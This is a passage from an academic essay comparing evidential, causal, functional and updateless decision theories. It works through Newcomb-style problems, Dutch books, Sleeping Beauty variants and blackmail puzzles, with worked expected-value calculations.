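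This change of mind doesn't violate Desire Reflection, because new evidence doesn't cause it. The agent may learn nothing between wanting the contract and refusing it, and the only difference is that they can no longer influence the forecast. Arntzenius's principle therefore counts against EDT and not CDT partly because it concerns changes in what the agent knows rather than in what they can affect. Followers of CDT find it obvious that advice should change when the agent's influence does, but followers of EDT can defend the change of advice in Viewcomb in much the same way, since the agent's evidence changes there.

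Meacham discusses another of CDT's conflicts, using Reed Richter's version of Death in Damascus. The agent starts halfway between the two cities and chooses a direction at every step. Each city is an hour away, nightfall is in five hours, and jackals will eat anyone still in the desert after dark. As the agent approaches one city, they become more confident that Death is waiting there, so CDT tells them to turn back. They wander for four hours, getting tired and thirsty, before heading for the nearer city. A plan to walk straight to either city would have been better, but an agent who follows CDT can't keep to it.

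### Must a theory recommend itself?

These conflicts suggest a general test, which Skyrms proposed in 1982. The test applies a decision theory to the choice of how to make all of one's later decisions. The theory is self-recommending if it ranks following itself among the best options.

No sensible theory passes in every situation. An agent who knows that a coin landed heads, but expects to forget this, would like to bind themselves to bet on heads. Someone who now values other people's happiness but expects to care only about money later would also like to restrict their future choices, as would an alcoholic who expects to give in to temptation. Meacham therefore considers only agents who will conditionalize, keep the same values and almost certainly follow their theory.

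EDT fails even this restricted test. Before seeing the transparent boxes, a follower of EDT would rather be someone who one-boxes whatever they see. Wells adds that in Newcomb Coin Toss, EDT recommends making sure one will follow CDT. He finds these failures troubling because the agent makes only a few decisions, forgets nothing and remains rational.

CDT fails too. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it recommends that an agent who can change how they make decisions stop using CDT for future problems, but keep using it for any Newcomb-style problem already under way. They think this disqualifies CDT as an account of rational choice. They also say everyone would be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because she would get more of what she wanted. A defender of CDT might then have to keep her from reading textbooks on the theory they consider correct.

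Some causalists deny that a theory must recommend itself. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Burgess, in his 2004 paper, and Joyce, in a 2015 conversation, accept that a rational agent's advice to themselves can change over time. On this view, the agent makes no mistake before or after the forecast.

One reason to side with Burgess and Joyce is that any theory can fail the test if someone rewards people for not following it. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves imagine a rule of always choosing the action that comes first in the alphabet. If a predictor pays a fortune to people who follow this rule and punishes everyone else, the rule is worth adopting, but that doesn't make it a good account of rational choice.

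Yudkowsky and Soares answer that such a predictor is unfair because she responds to how people decide. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what she thinks they will do, and anyone can get the million by predictably one-boxing. This difference is real, but a causalist can agree that the predictor treats all one-boxers alike and still deny that an agent should one-box after the forecast. A failure of self-recommendation shows that the agent would benefit from a different disposition. It is a failure of the theory only if acts are rational when they come from the best disposition to have.

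### The Binding Principle

In 2004, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne offered a different defence, arguing that these agents have a good theory but lack a useful ability. Their main example is Satan's Apple, in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve in turn over two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth a proportional share. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10.

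Taking one more piece never changes whether the total is infinite, so each piece is worth taking whatever Eve does about the others. If she regards her choices as independent, EDT and CDT both recommend taking every piece. She then ends up with −9, although taking only the first hundred pieces would have given her nearly 1. If she could commit at the start to stopping, either theory would let her do so.

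Meacham states the general idea as the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Agents can bind themselves, in this sense, if they have an extra option that leads straight to the result of a plan. Willpower doesn't count as binding, because an agent who follows EDT or CDT at every step would never use it to go against the theory's advice.

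The principle is a better excuse for EDT than for CDT. In the transparent Newcomb problem, a follower of EDT who hasn't seen the boxes can bind themselves to one-box even after the forecast, because doing so is still evidence of a full box. A follower of CDT has to bind themselves before the forecast. In Meacham's example, the predictor makes her forecast before the agent is born, so a follower of CDT two-boxes and usually gets only $1,000, even with the power to bind themselves.

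Meacham rejects the principle because giving agents the power to bind themselves changes the decision problem. If Eve would be all right with that power, this shows only that she would be all right in a different situation. He compares the principle to defending CDT in Death in Damascus by giving the agent a random device that Death can't predict, which doesn't tell someone without the device what to do. Knowing everything would also help an agent, but that doesn't excuse a theory for giving bad advice to people who don't know everything.

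He accepts a weaker principle: if no decision rule can avoid a result without binding, the result doesn't count against any particular rule. But this doesn't excuse EDT or CDT in the cases above, since an agent could simply choose whatever they would have wanted to bind themselves to at the start. Meacham calls a theory that does this "cohesive decision theory". Eve could follow it and stop after a hundred pieces, even if she had no way to bind herself.

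### Which theory each conflict counts against

Wells applies the weaker principle only to the theories under comparison. A result that they all share does not count against any one of them, but a result that one of them avoids without binding counts against the others. This makes it possible to sort the conflicts:

| Case | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Viewcomb | Pays up to $799,000 not to look | Has no reason to pay |
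| Newcomb's problem with an opaque box | One-boxes, as planned | Would bind itself to one-box, then two-boxes |
| Walking between Damascus and Aleppo | Goes to one city | Keeps turning back |
| Transparent Newcomb problem | Would bind itself to one-box, then two-boxes | Would bind itself to one-box, then two-boxes |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Would bind itself to pay, then refuses | Would bind itself to pay, then refuses |
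| Satan's Apple | Would bind itself to stop, then takes every piece | Would bind itself to stop, then takes every piece |

The fees in Viewcomb and Newcomb Coin Toss count against EDT alone, because followers of CDT avoid both without binding themselves. The opaque box and the walk between the cities count against CDT alone. These cases therefore don't show that either theory is the consistent one. EDT's followers are in conflict with themselves when they expect to learn something that their action would otherwise have been evidence about, and CDT's followers are when they expect to lose their influence over something that responds to what they will do.

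The remaining cases favor neither EDT nor CDT. They count against both only if the comparison includes a theory that avoids them, such as FDT or Meacham's cohesive theory. Under such a theory, an agent who can see $1,001,000 must take only $1,000,000, and most people who work on these problems find this requirement harder to accept than the conflict it removes.

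## Bets that lose money

When an agent's earlier and later judgements conflict, someone else may be able to profit by trading with them at both times. Philosophers test for this with Dutch books, sets of bets that an agent finds acceptable one at a time but that together guarantee a loss.

If someone is 60% confident that it will rain tomorrow and also 60% confident that it will not, they would pay $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains and $6 for a ticket worth $10 if it stays dry. Whatever the weather, they spend $12 and get back $10. They lose money because they value the two tickets together at $12 when the pair is worth exactly $10, and this fault in their opinions exists even if nobody sells them the tickets. As Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) note in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, some of the most influential arguments for maximizing expected utility are Dutch books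 like this one, so followers of EDT and CDT can't easily dismiss the method.

If an agent loses money because a bookmaker deceived them, the loss doesn't show that the agent is irrational. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, Briggs (2009) imagines an agent who thinks rain is 50% likely. If it is going to stay dry, the bookmaker offers the agent a $5 ticket that pays $10 for rain. If it is going to rain, the bookmaker offers a ticket that pays for dry weather. The agent always loses, but would refuse the tickets if they knew how the bookmaker chose which one to offer. Briggs therefore counts a set of bets as a Dutch book only if the agent would accept them when fully informed about the arrangement.

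A Dutch book also differs from a set of bets that loses money on average, because it leaves the agent poorer in every possible outcome. That loss is harder to deny than an average loss, which depends on probabilities. EDT and CDT disagree about which probabilities to use, so a follower of CDT can deny that a bet with a negative V is a bad one.

### Two boxes for sale

Oesterheld and Conitzer first describe an offer that loses CDT's followers money on average. A seller has two boxes, priced at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday, she put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not choose. One box therefore contains $3 if she predicted a purchase, and both do if she predicted no purchase. She and the buyer both believe her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

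Under EDT, whichever box the buyer chooses has a 25% chance of containing the money:

V(buying a box) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

V(buying nothing) = 0

EDT recommends buying nothing. Under CDT, the buyer uses the probabilities they have before taking their own choice into account. Let p1 and p2 be their probabilities that the seller forecast a purchase of box 1 and of box 2, and let p0 be their probability that she forecast no purchase. Box 1 contains money unless she forecast that the buyer would choose it, and the same goes for box 2:

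P(money in box 1) = p0 + p2

P(money in box 2) = p0 + p1

The two probabilities add up to 2p0 + p1 + p2. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1, the total is 1 + p0, which is at least 1. At least one of the two probabilities is therefore one half or more, so at least one box has an expected value of $1.50 or more. CDT recommends paying $1 for it, whatever the buyer expects to do.

The buyer knows that at least one box contains money, but ignores the evidence that their own choice gives about which one. After paying, they take this evidence into account and agree with the seller that the box they bought is probably empty and worth only 75 cents on average.

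The offer resembles Death in Damascus, except that the buyer can decline it for free. CDT's followers pay to take part anyway, whereas two-boxers in Newcomb's problem leave with at least $1,000 more than they brought.

The seller can still profit on average if she is right only 51% of the time instead of 75%, by using $2.02 instead of $3. A random guess would be right half the time, because someone who follows CDT will buy one of the two boxes. With $2.02, CDT values at least one box at $1.01 or more, but buyers find the money only 49% of the time and get back about 99 cents on average.

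### Making the loss certain

If the seller were never wrong, every buyer would lose a dollar, and the offer would already be a Dutch book. To guarantee a loss when she can be wrong, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier stage. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. She hasn't tried to forecast whether the buyer will accept this offer, and the buyer can't commit on Monday to refusing the boxes on Tuesday.

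On Monday, a follower of CDT knows that they will buy a box on Tuesday if they get the chance. Because they are not choosing a box yet, they think about Tuesday's choice as an onlooker would, and expect the box they buy to be empty 75% of the time:

U(paying to cancel) = −0.20

U(not paying) = 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

CDT recommends paying, so the buyer is certain to lose 20 cents. They would have lost nothing by refusing both offers. Someone who followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday would pay too, so the loss comes from what CDT recommends on Tuesday.

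A simpler scheme would let buyers, who regret their purchase at once, return the box for a small fee, but a buyer who expected to return it might not buy it in the first place. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an online essay by Demski, avoids this problem by using a version of Death in Damascus where Death is never wrong. An agent who is undecided between the cities thinks they have a 50% chance of survival. As they choose a city, they can pay 1 for a bet that returns 3 if they survive. CDT values this bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so the agent takes it.

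Immediately afterwards, someone offers the agent 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if the agent survives. The agent has now chosen a city and is sure they will die, so they accept. The two payments of 3 cancel out, and the agent has lost 0.5 whether they live or die. The agent could foresee the second offer, but it will come whether or not they take the first bet, so CDT gives them no reason to refuse the first. One commenter suggests that a follower of CDT might instead never act, because whenever they are about to choose one city, the other looks better.

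### Replies on behalf of CDT

Defenders of CDT can argue that nobody could set up the sale, because nobody can predict a follower of CDT accurately enough. If the seller could not predict the buyer at all, the buyer would find $3 at least half the time and so gain an average of 50 cents or more.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that most people are somewhat predictable even when this puts them at a disadvantage. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer is a deterministic program, anyone who knows its code can predict it perfectly. Oesterheld and Conitzer find it unsatisfactory to conclude that no such program can follow CDT.

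A follower of CDT may still lose money when given a coin that the seller can't predict. Under CDT, tossing the coin is never better than buying the more promising box, so the buyer may choose without it. If the seller can see the buyer toss the coin, she can also discourage its use by emptying both boxes when that happens. Tossing it then causes the buyer to lose, so CDT recommends against it.

Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't help, because a buyer without a coin to flip has no ratifiable choice. Someone who has decided to buy box 1 expects the money to be in box 2, and someone who has decided to buy box 2 expects it to be in box 1. Someone who has decided to buy nothing expects money in both boxes, so buying either one looks better.

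A more promising repair lets the buyer have several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. If the buyer judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, they will refuse both boxes. They will still two-box in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is worth $1,000 more on every set. This keeps the buyer from losing money and preserves the dominance argument, but it gives up the usual assumption that a rational agent has a single degree of belief in each possibility. In *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, Solomon proposes a related defence for a very similar problem, based on the agent's aversion to risk.

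Others may accept the loss and deny that it shows irrationality. In Newcomb's problem, a follower of CDT can explain why their advice changes after the forecast, since they can no longer influence it. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that no such event occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer learns nothing relevant in that time, and the seller already made her forecast on Sunday. The advice changes only because the buyer treats their present choice differently from their future ones.

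Briggs's work suggests another defence. Some Dutch books show that an agent is incoherent, while others show only self-doubt, the agent's suspicion that they will be incoherent later. Self-doubt can be reasonable, for instance before taking a drug that will distort one's judgement. On this defence, Monday's payment would be protection against a bad decision on Tuesday, but a follower of CDT can't regard Tuesday's purchase as a lapse of judgement, because CDT recommends it.

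The loss also raises a problem for the argument for two-boxing. That argument relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off, as Schwarz puts it in the blog post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. According to Ahmed, whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices. Anyone who pays on Monday breaks the second principle, since they know that refusing both offers would leave them 20 cents better off. A causalist can reject the second principle because nobody makes Tuesday's choice on Monday, but they then need a reason to accept the principle for single acts and not for sequences.

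### Sleeping Beauty

The Dutch books against EDT exploit an agent's uncertainty about what day it is, as in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Beauty wakes only on Monday if a coin lands heads, but on both Monday and Tuesday if it lands tails. Halfers argue that when she wakes, she should assign heads a probability of one half, because she always knew she would wake and has learned nothing new about the coin. Thirders argue for one third, because over many repetitions only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

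Christopher Hitchcock proposed a Dutch book against halfers in 2004. On Sunday, a bookmaker sells Beauty a bet that costs 15 and pays 30 if the coin lands tails. Every time she wakes, he sells her another bet that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | No bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who follows CDT considers each bet fair, and a tiny discount would make her accept them all. But a halfer who follows EDT refuses the bets offered after Sunday. If the coin landed tails, accepting now is evidence that she also accepts on the other day, so she would lose 20 in total. This makes the bet worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20 = −5 to her.

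Briggs found a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. One bet, offered on Sunday, wins 15 on heads and loses 15 on tails. Another, offered at each waking, loses 20 on heads and wins 5 on tails. When Beauty wakes, she gives tails a probability of two thirds and expects to win the waking bet twice if the coin landed tails, so she values it at (1/3) × (−20) + (2/3) × 10 = 0. If each bet is slightly discounted, she accepts them all and loses about 5 however the coin lands.

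Briggs proves that, under certain background assumptions, Beauty is safe in the other two combinations. This is because the extra waking after tails should affect her betting exactly once, and it does so by raising the probability of tails for a thirder who follows CDT and by doubling the amount at stake for a halfer who follows EDT. A halfer who follows CDT leaves the extra waking out, and a thirder who follows EDT counts it in both the probability and the stake.

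| | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Halfer | Loses to Hitchcock's bets | Safe under Briggs's assumptions |
| Thirder | Safe under Briggs's assumptions | Loses to Briggs's bets |

Briggs concludes that followers of CDT should answer one third and followers of EDT one half. *A Dutch book for CDT thirders* (Korzukhin, 2020) challenges the first claim by constructing a Dutch book against thirders who follow CDT, in a more general version of the problem. Given Hitchcock's result, this would mean that CDT's followers can lose whichever answer they give. It would also mean, given Briggs's result, that thirders can lose whichever theory they follow, which favours one half. Much as Ahmed did with the bets on the past, Korzukhin blames CDT for letting outcomes that the agent knows are impossible influence the decision.

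Schwarz's blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* defends a halfer who follows CDT and loses money. In his version, Beauty loses $5 for certain if she accepts every bet. Schwarz argues that her two possible wakings are like the prisoners in a twin prisoner's dilemma. If she is going to accept on any other waking, refusing now would turn a certain loss of $5 into an expected loss of $15. She would prefer to refuse on both days, but at each waking she controls only one choice.

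This reply should satisfy anyone who would defect against a twin, but it is less persuasive to people who already doubt the advice to defect. A commenter on the post also objects that Beauty, unlike two prisoners, is one person and bears both losses herself. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), which defends the halfer position, argues that CDT is unsuitable for the problem and that Hitchcock's bets are therefore no objection to halfers.

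### White, black and grey rooms

Briggs's results suggest that halfers who follow EDT are safe. Conitzer shows that they are no longer safe when Beauty's wakings are similar but not identical. In this version, she always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, again without remembering the earlier waking. A first coin decides whether Monday's room is white or black. A second coin decides whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

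The bookmaker offers two kinds of bet:

- Bet 1 is on offer once, on Sunday. It costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin lands on "grey".
- Bet 2 is on offer each time Beauty wakes in a white or black room. It costs 24 and pays 33 if the second coin landed on "opposite".

| Monday's room | Tuesday's room | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |
| White | Black | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
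| Black | White | −20 | +9 and +9 | −2 |
| Black | Grey | +22 | −24 | −2 |

Anyone who accepts every bet therefore loses 2. Both theories recommend Bet 1, which has an expected value of 0.5 × 42 − 20 = 1. If Beauty wakes in a white room, she can rule out the last row of the table, and the other three are equally likely. Halfers and thirders agree about this because each remaining row contains exactly one white room. The probability that the second coin landed on "opposite" is therefore two thirds.

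Under CDT, Beauty considers only the bet in front of her:

U(accepting Bet 2) = (2/3) × 9 − (1/3) × 24 = −2

CDT recommends refusing, so its followers escape the Dutch book. Under EDT, accepting in the white room is evidence that she also accepts in the black room, if there is one:

V(accepting Bet 2) = (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4

V(refusing Bet 2) = 0

EDT recommends accepting. The same reasoning applies in a black room, so a follower of EDT accepts every bet and is certain to lose 2.

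Beauty might wake in a black room in three of the four rows, and accepting the bet there loses money only in the last one. Her calculation goes wrong because being in a white room rules out that row, so she counts only the black rooms in which the bet wins. Before the experiment, she would have seen that always accepting Bet 2 loses an average of 3.

The Dutch book works only if Beauty's choice is evidence about a situation she can tell apart from her own. If accepting in a white room were no evidence about what she does in a black one, EDT would value Bet 2 at −2, as CDT does. Briggs's proof doesn't apply because it assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking, and here she can tell the rooms apart.

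A follower of EDT could object that Beauty's choices in the two rooms are not connected. Conitzer thinks this would be unreasonable, since the bets are identical and she has no reason to care about the colour of the walls. If we see someone treat a person on their left kindly, we expect them to be kind to people on their right too. The argument needs only one coherent case in which the choices are connected, and we can imagine a brain scan showing that colour has no influence on Beauty's decisions. It doesn't matter that a different scan could show her using different parts of her brain in white and black rooms, in which case her choices might be unconnected. She also doesn't have to be certain of the connection, since the bets still work if she is 99% confident that she would make the same choice in both rooms.

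### Counting evidence twice

Paul Christiano has argued that a follower of EDT can make the same kind of mistake without ever losing their memory. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an online essay by Anthony DiGiovanni, discusses the case. An agent thinks a mathematical statement is 50% likely to be true. They check it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and the calculator displays "true". They should now be 99% confident in the statement, and it seems they should bet accordingly.

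Christiano supposes that the universe is large enough to contain many copies of the agent facing the same decision, and that the agent cares about the copies' winnings as much as their own. Suppose there are 100 copies, including the agent, each with their own calculator. A bet wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. Someone who is 99% confident should refuse, since the bet is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$9.01.

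But a follower of EDT also considers everyone who has seen the same result, because they will all choose alike:

| | Statement true | Statement false |
|---|---|---|
| Probability after seeing the result | 99% | 1% |
| Copies whose calculators show "true" | 99 | 1 |
| Result for each copy who bets | +$1 | −$1,000 |

V(betting) = 0.99 × 99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 88.01

EDT recommends the bet, and would do so even if the possible loss were $9,800. It counts the calculator's reliability twice, once in the agent's 99% confidence and again in the size of the winning group, which is 99 times as large as the losing one. Before anyone used a calculator, the agent would have given each possibility a probability of one half and valued a plan to bet after seeing "true" at 0.5 × 99 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −$450.50.

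Thirders who follow EDT make this same mistake in Briggs's Dutch book, and reasoning like a halfer corrects it. At least one copy sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so the agent's probability stays at one half and only the number of copies matters. EDT then recommends betting only if the possible loss is below $99, which is what 99% confidence would normally justify. The drawback is that the agent's official degree of belief does not change when a reliable calculator confirms the statement. Christiano accepts something like this. He holds that followers of EDT should evaluate their options using the probabilities they had before the observation, which in effect means choosing a policy.

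DiGiovanni thinks the agent should keep the updated belief. The probability of a statement should not depend on someone's decision theory or on how much they care about other people, yet the double counting appears only if the agent follows EDT and cares about their copies. A selfish agent with the same evidence would refuse the $1,000 bet. DiGiovanni adds that an agent who can commit in advance will avoid a Dutch book by committing to refuse one of the bets. If they can't, the later choice isn't a mistake just because the bets looked bad from an earlier standpoint. This defence is consistent, but it requires the agent to accept a bet that they would have paid to rule out an hour earlier.

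### What the bookmaker and the agent need

The two kinds of exploitation make different demands on the people involved:

| Argument | What the bookmaker's side must know | What the agent must believe |
|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer, against CDT | Something about which box the buyer will choose | That the forecast is better than chance |
| Conitzer's bets, against EDT | Only what Beauty knows | That she would choose alike in white and black rooms |

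Conitzer's bookmaker does not need to know more than Beauty does. Following a suggestion by Hitchcock, he can go to sleep when she does, lose his memory in the same way, and offer a bet whenever they wake in a white or black room. Beauty then learns nothing from the offers, and she loses money even if he explains his whole strategy on Sunday.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller seems to have an unfair advantage because she has forecast the buyer's choice. They reply that a separate predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside. A causalist might object that someone still has to know more than the buyer, and Conitzer himself has argued in another paper that such knowledge is just as troubling when a third party has it. But his worry there is that a hidden fact determines which bets the agent gets to consider, whereas here the buyer gets the same offers whatever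 the forecast was. The buyer also knows exactly how the predictor fills the boxes and still pays, so the arrangement satisfies Briggs's requirement that the agent be fully informed.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard XOR blackmail as a reliable way to extract money from followers of EDT. It also requires a predictor, but its victims lose only on average compared with people who refuse.

Few people will ever lose their memory between bets, as the argument against EDT requires, whereas anyone who can predict CDT's followers slightly better than chance has a reason to offer them the boxes. Conitzer avoids the need for memory loss by replacing Beauty with two people who think alike, share a bank account and can't communicate. One wakes whenever Beauty would have woken in a white room, and the other whenever she would have woken in a black one. If both follow EDT, their joint account loses 2. Conitzer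 admits that a loss shared between two people is less clearly a sign that either is irrational. The argument also applies only when a choice is evidence about other, similar choices, and not when it is evidence about something else, such as a lesion or a predictor's forecast. EDT's defenders might therefore restrict the theory to the latter cases, though Conitzer doubts whether they could do so coherently.

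## Choosing a policy instead of an action

Many of the failures of both EDT and CDT arise because an agent has a plan, learns something, and then follows a theory that recommends abandoning the plan. Updateless agents avoid this by choosing the policy that looks best given their beliefs before the observation, and following it afterward. FDT includes this change and a second one, which concerns what an agent should treat as depending on their choice. People often treat the two changes as one, although they fix different failures.

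### Two separate changes

Under the first change, agents score policies instead of actions, and they use the probabilities they had before an observation rather than after it.

An agent that chooses a policy using its earlier beliefs can still act on what it learns later. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He objects that the earlier beliefs favour avocado. Demski replies in the comments that, by those same beliefs, an even better policy is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, which in this case is hummus.

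The second change is in what the agent treats as varying with its choice. In FDT, this is whatever depends on the output of the agent's decision procedure. In EDT, it is everything the choice is evidence about, and in CDT, it is only the choice's effects.

Soares and Fallenstein find both ideas in updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed online in 2009. They trace the idea of choosing whole policies to the philosopher David Gauthier, and say that Yudkowsky and Spohn independently discovered the second idea.

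MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, show that the kind of dependence a theory uses (evidential, causal or functional) can be chosen separately from whether it updates, which gives six theories. FDT is the functional theory without updating. A functional theory with updating would recommend cooperating with a twin but taking both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem.

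### The rules in symbols

Let w stand for a complete way the world might turn out, u(w) for its utility, e for the agent's observation and π for a policy. P gives the agent's probabilities before the observation. An intervention, written do(X), sets X to a chosen value, lets the effects of X change to match, and leaves everything else alone. After an observation, the two standard theories score an action like this:

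EDT: V(A) = Σ P(w|A, e) × u(w)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(w|do(A), e) × u(w)

The updateless versions score a policy and leave out the observation:

Updateless EDT: V(π) = Σ P(w|π) × u(w)

Updateless CDT: U(π) = Σ P(w|do(π)) × u(w)

MacDermott and colleagues point out that scoring policies isn't enough if the agent still updates on what it sees. Someone who sees that the transparent box is full, and takes this as given, will value a policy of two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000, which is the same comparison as before.

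For the functional theories, let f be the function from observations to actions that the agent's decision procedure computes:

FDT: F(A) = Σ P(w|do(f(e) = A)) × u(w)

Dai's theory: D(π) = Σ P(w|do(f = π)) × u(w)

Here the intervention changes a mathematical fact and everything that depends on it. In FDT's formula, the observation only picks out which output to vary. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to vary the whole policy, as in the second formula, but say this matters only in some multi-agent problems. Suppose someone copies an agent, shows one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2, and pays both if they name different letters. An agent choosing a whole policy can assign A to 1 and B to 2, but an agent who varies only their response to 1 has to guess what the other copy will do.

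The formula for Dai's theory is one interpretation of it. MacDermott and colleagues note that Dai intended an evidential theory about algorithms, which would condition on f = π instead of intervening on it. They group Dai's theory with FDT because both seem meant to capture the same notion of dependence.

Meacham arrived at a similar rule without using algorithms. Let P₀ and u₀ be the agent's initial probabilities and utilities:

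Cohesive decision theory: C(π) = Σ P₀(w : π) × u₀(w)

The colon can mean either conditional probability or causal supposition, so the theory has an evidential and a causal version. Meacham's policies cover every decision the agent might ever face. He also gives a variant for agents who don't know what their initial beliefs were. These agents use their current utilities and average over the initial beliefs they might have had.

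### The transparent boxes and the hitchhiker

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the predictor fills the main box only if she forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing both boxes full. If she is right 99% of the time about each policy, the four policies have these expected winnings:

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Two-box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = $990,010 |
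| One-box | One-box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 behind only if the main box is full. Updateless EDT and FDT both recommend it, so their followers usually see a full box and take $1,000,000.

Under FDT, agents who see the million and consider two-boxing must imagine that the box would probably have been empty. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is odd to imagine while looking at the money, but argue that it is justified because the predictor is examining the same reasoning the agent is now going through.

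Parfit's hitchhiker is the same problem with different starting wealth. The driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, so for an agent deciding in advance what to do in the city:

V(paying) = 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

V(refusing) = 0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

Each figure is $1,001,000 less than the corresponding figure for the transparent boxes. Someone who pays the driver only because paying is the better policy therefore has the same reason to leave the $1,000 behind.

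### Threats, fees and double counting

Updateless EDT also avoids the failures in which EDT's followers pay for good news. It evaluates a plan to pay as if the letter or the red light had not yet appeared. Judged that way, the plan costs money on average and prevents nothing, so updateless EDT recommends refusing in both XOR blackmail and Torture. In Christiano's calculator case, it counts the calculator's reliability only once and recommends against the bet.

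Meacham observes that, in the baseball bets, followers of EDT who could bind themselves would commit to betting on the Yankees before hearing whether their bet will win. An updateless follower of EDT bets on the Yankees without being bound, and gains $0.70 a game instead of losing $0.70.

Soares and Fallenstein describe another kind of blackmail in which EDT and CDT both do badly. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a blackmailer has information that would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once it is running, paying costs the agent $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend paying, which makes agents who follow either theory attractive targets.

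Someone with a policy of refusing loses money only if the blackmailer wrongly forecasts that they will pay. If this happens 0.09% of the time, refusing costs an average of $900 and paying costs $1,000, so FDT recommends refusing even after the demand has arrived. If the error rate is above 0.1%, FDT recommends paying. FDT therefore recommends defying only those threats that a reputation for defiance is likely enough to prevent.

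### What updateless choice leaves uncured

Updateless choice makes no difference when the agent has observed nothing relevant. In the smoking lesion problem, suppose the agent can't detect any urge to smoke. A policy of refraining is still evidence that they don't have the lesion, so updateless EDT recommends refraining, as ordinary EDT does.

If the agent can detect the urge to smoke, and the lesion affects smoking only through that urge, the agent's policy for responding to urges need not be evidence about the lesion. Updateless EDT then recommends smoking, but for much the same reason as the tickle defence does.

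FDT recommends smoking even if the agent can't detect the urge. In Yudkowsky and Soares's model, people with the lesion enjoy smoking, other people slightly dislike it, and the agent doesn't know their own preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares vary only the output of the procedure that uses a smoker's preferences, which leaves the probability of the lesion unchanged. This output controls what the agent does only if the agent has the lesion, so if that probability is one half, smoking is worth $500 more than refraining.

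MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as this one. But Schwarz's second version of the smoking lesion was meant to be well defined, and it has no observation for the agent to set aside either. Updateless EDT also faces Spohn's difficulty about extreme beliefs, because an agent who is certain of following one policy can't evaluate any other.

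The table compares the theories' recommendations:

| Case | EDT | CDT | Updateless EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, opaque box | One-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a twin | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Random coin against Death | Buy | Decline | Buy | Buy |
| Transparent boxes, both full | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box |
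| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Refuse | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| Threat to publish, 0.09% error | Pay | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Torture | Pay | Keep the dollar | Keep the dollar | Keep the dollar |
| Smoking lesion, urges unknown | Refrain | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |

Someone who accepts one-boxing in the opaque case can therefore get most of FDT's recommendations from updateless EDT, without having to say what would follow if a mathematical function had a different output.

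### When an updateless follower of CDT still two-boxes

Updateless CDT's recommendations are less stable because they depend on what the agent's policy causes. If the predictor bases her forecast on the physical state that fixes the agent's policy, the policy helps cause the forecast. Intervening on the policy then changes what is in the box, so updateless CDT recommends one-boxing whether the boxes are opaque or transparent.

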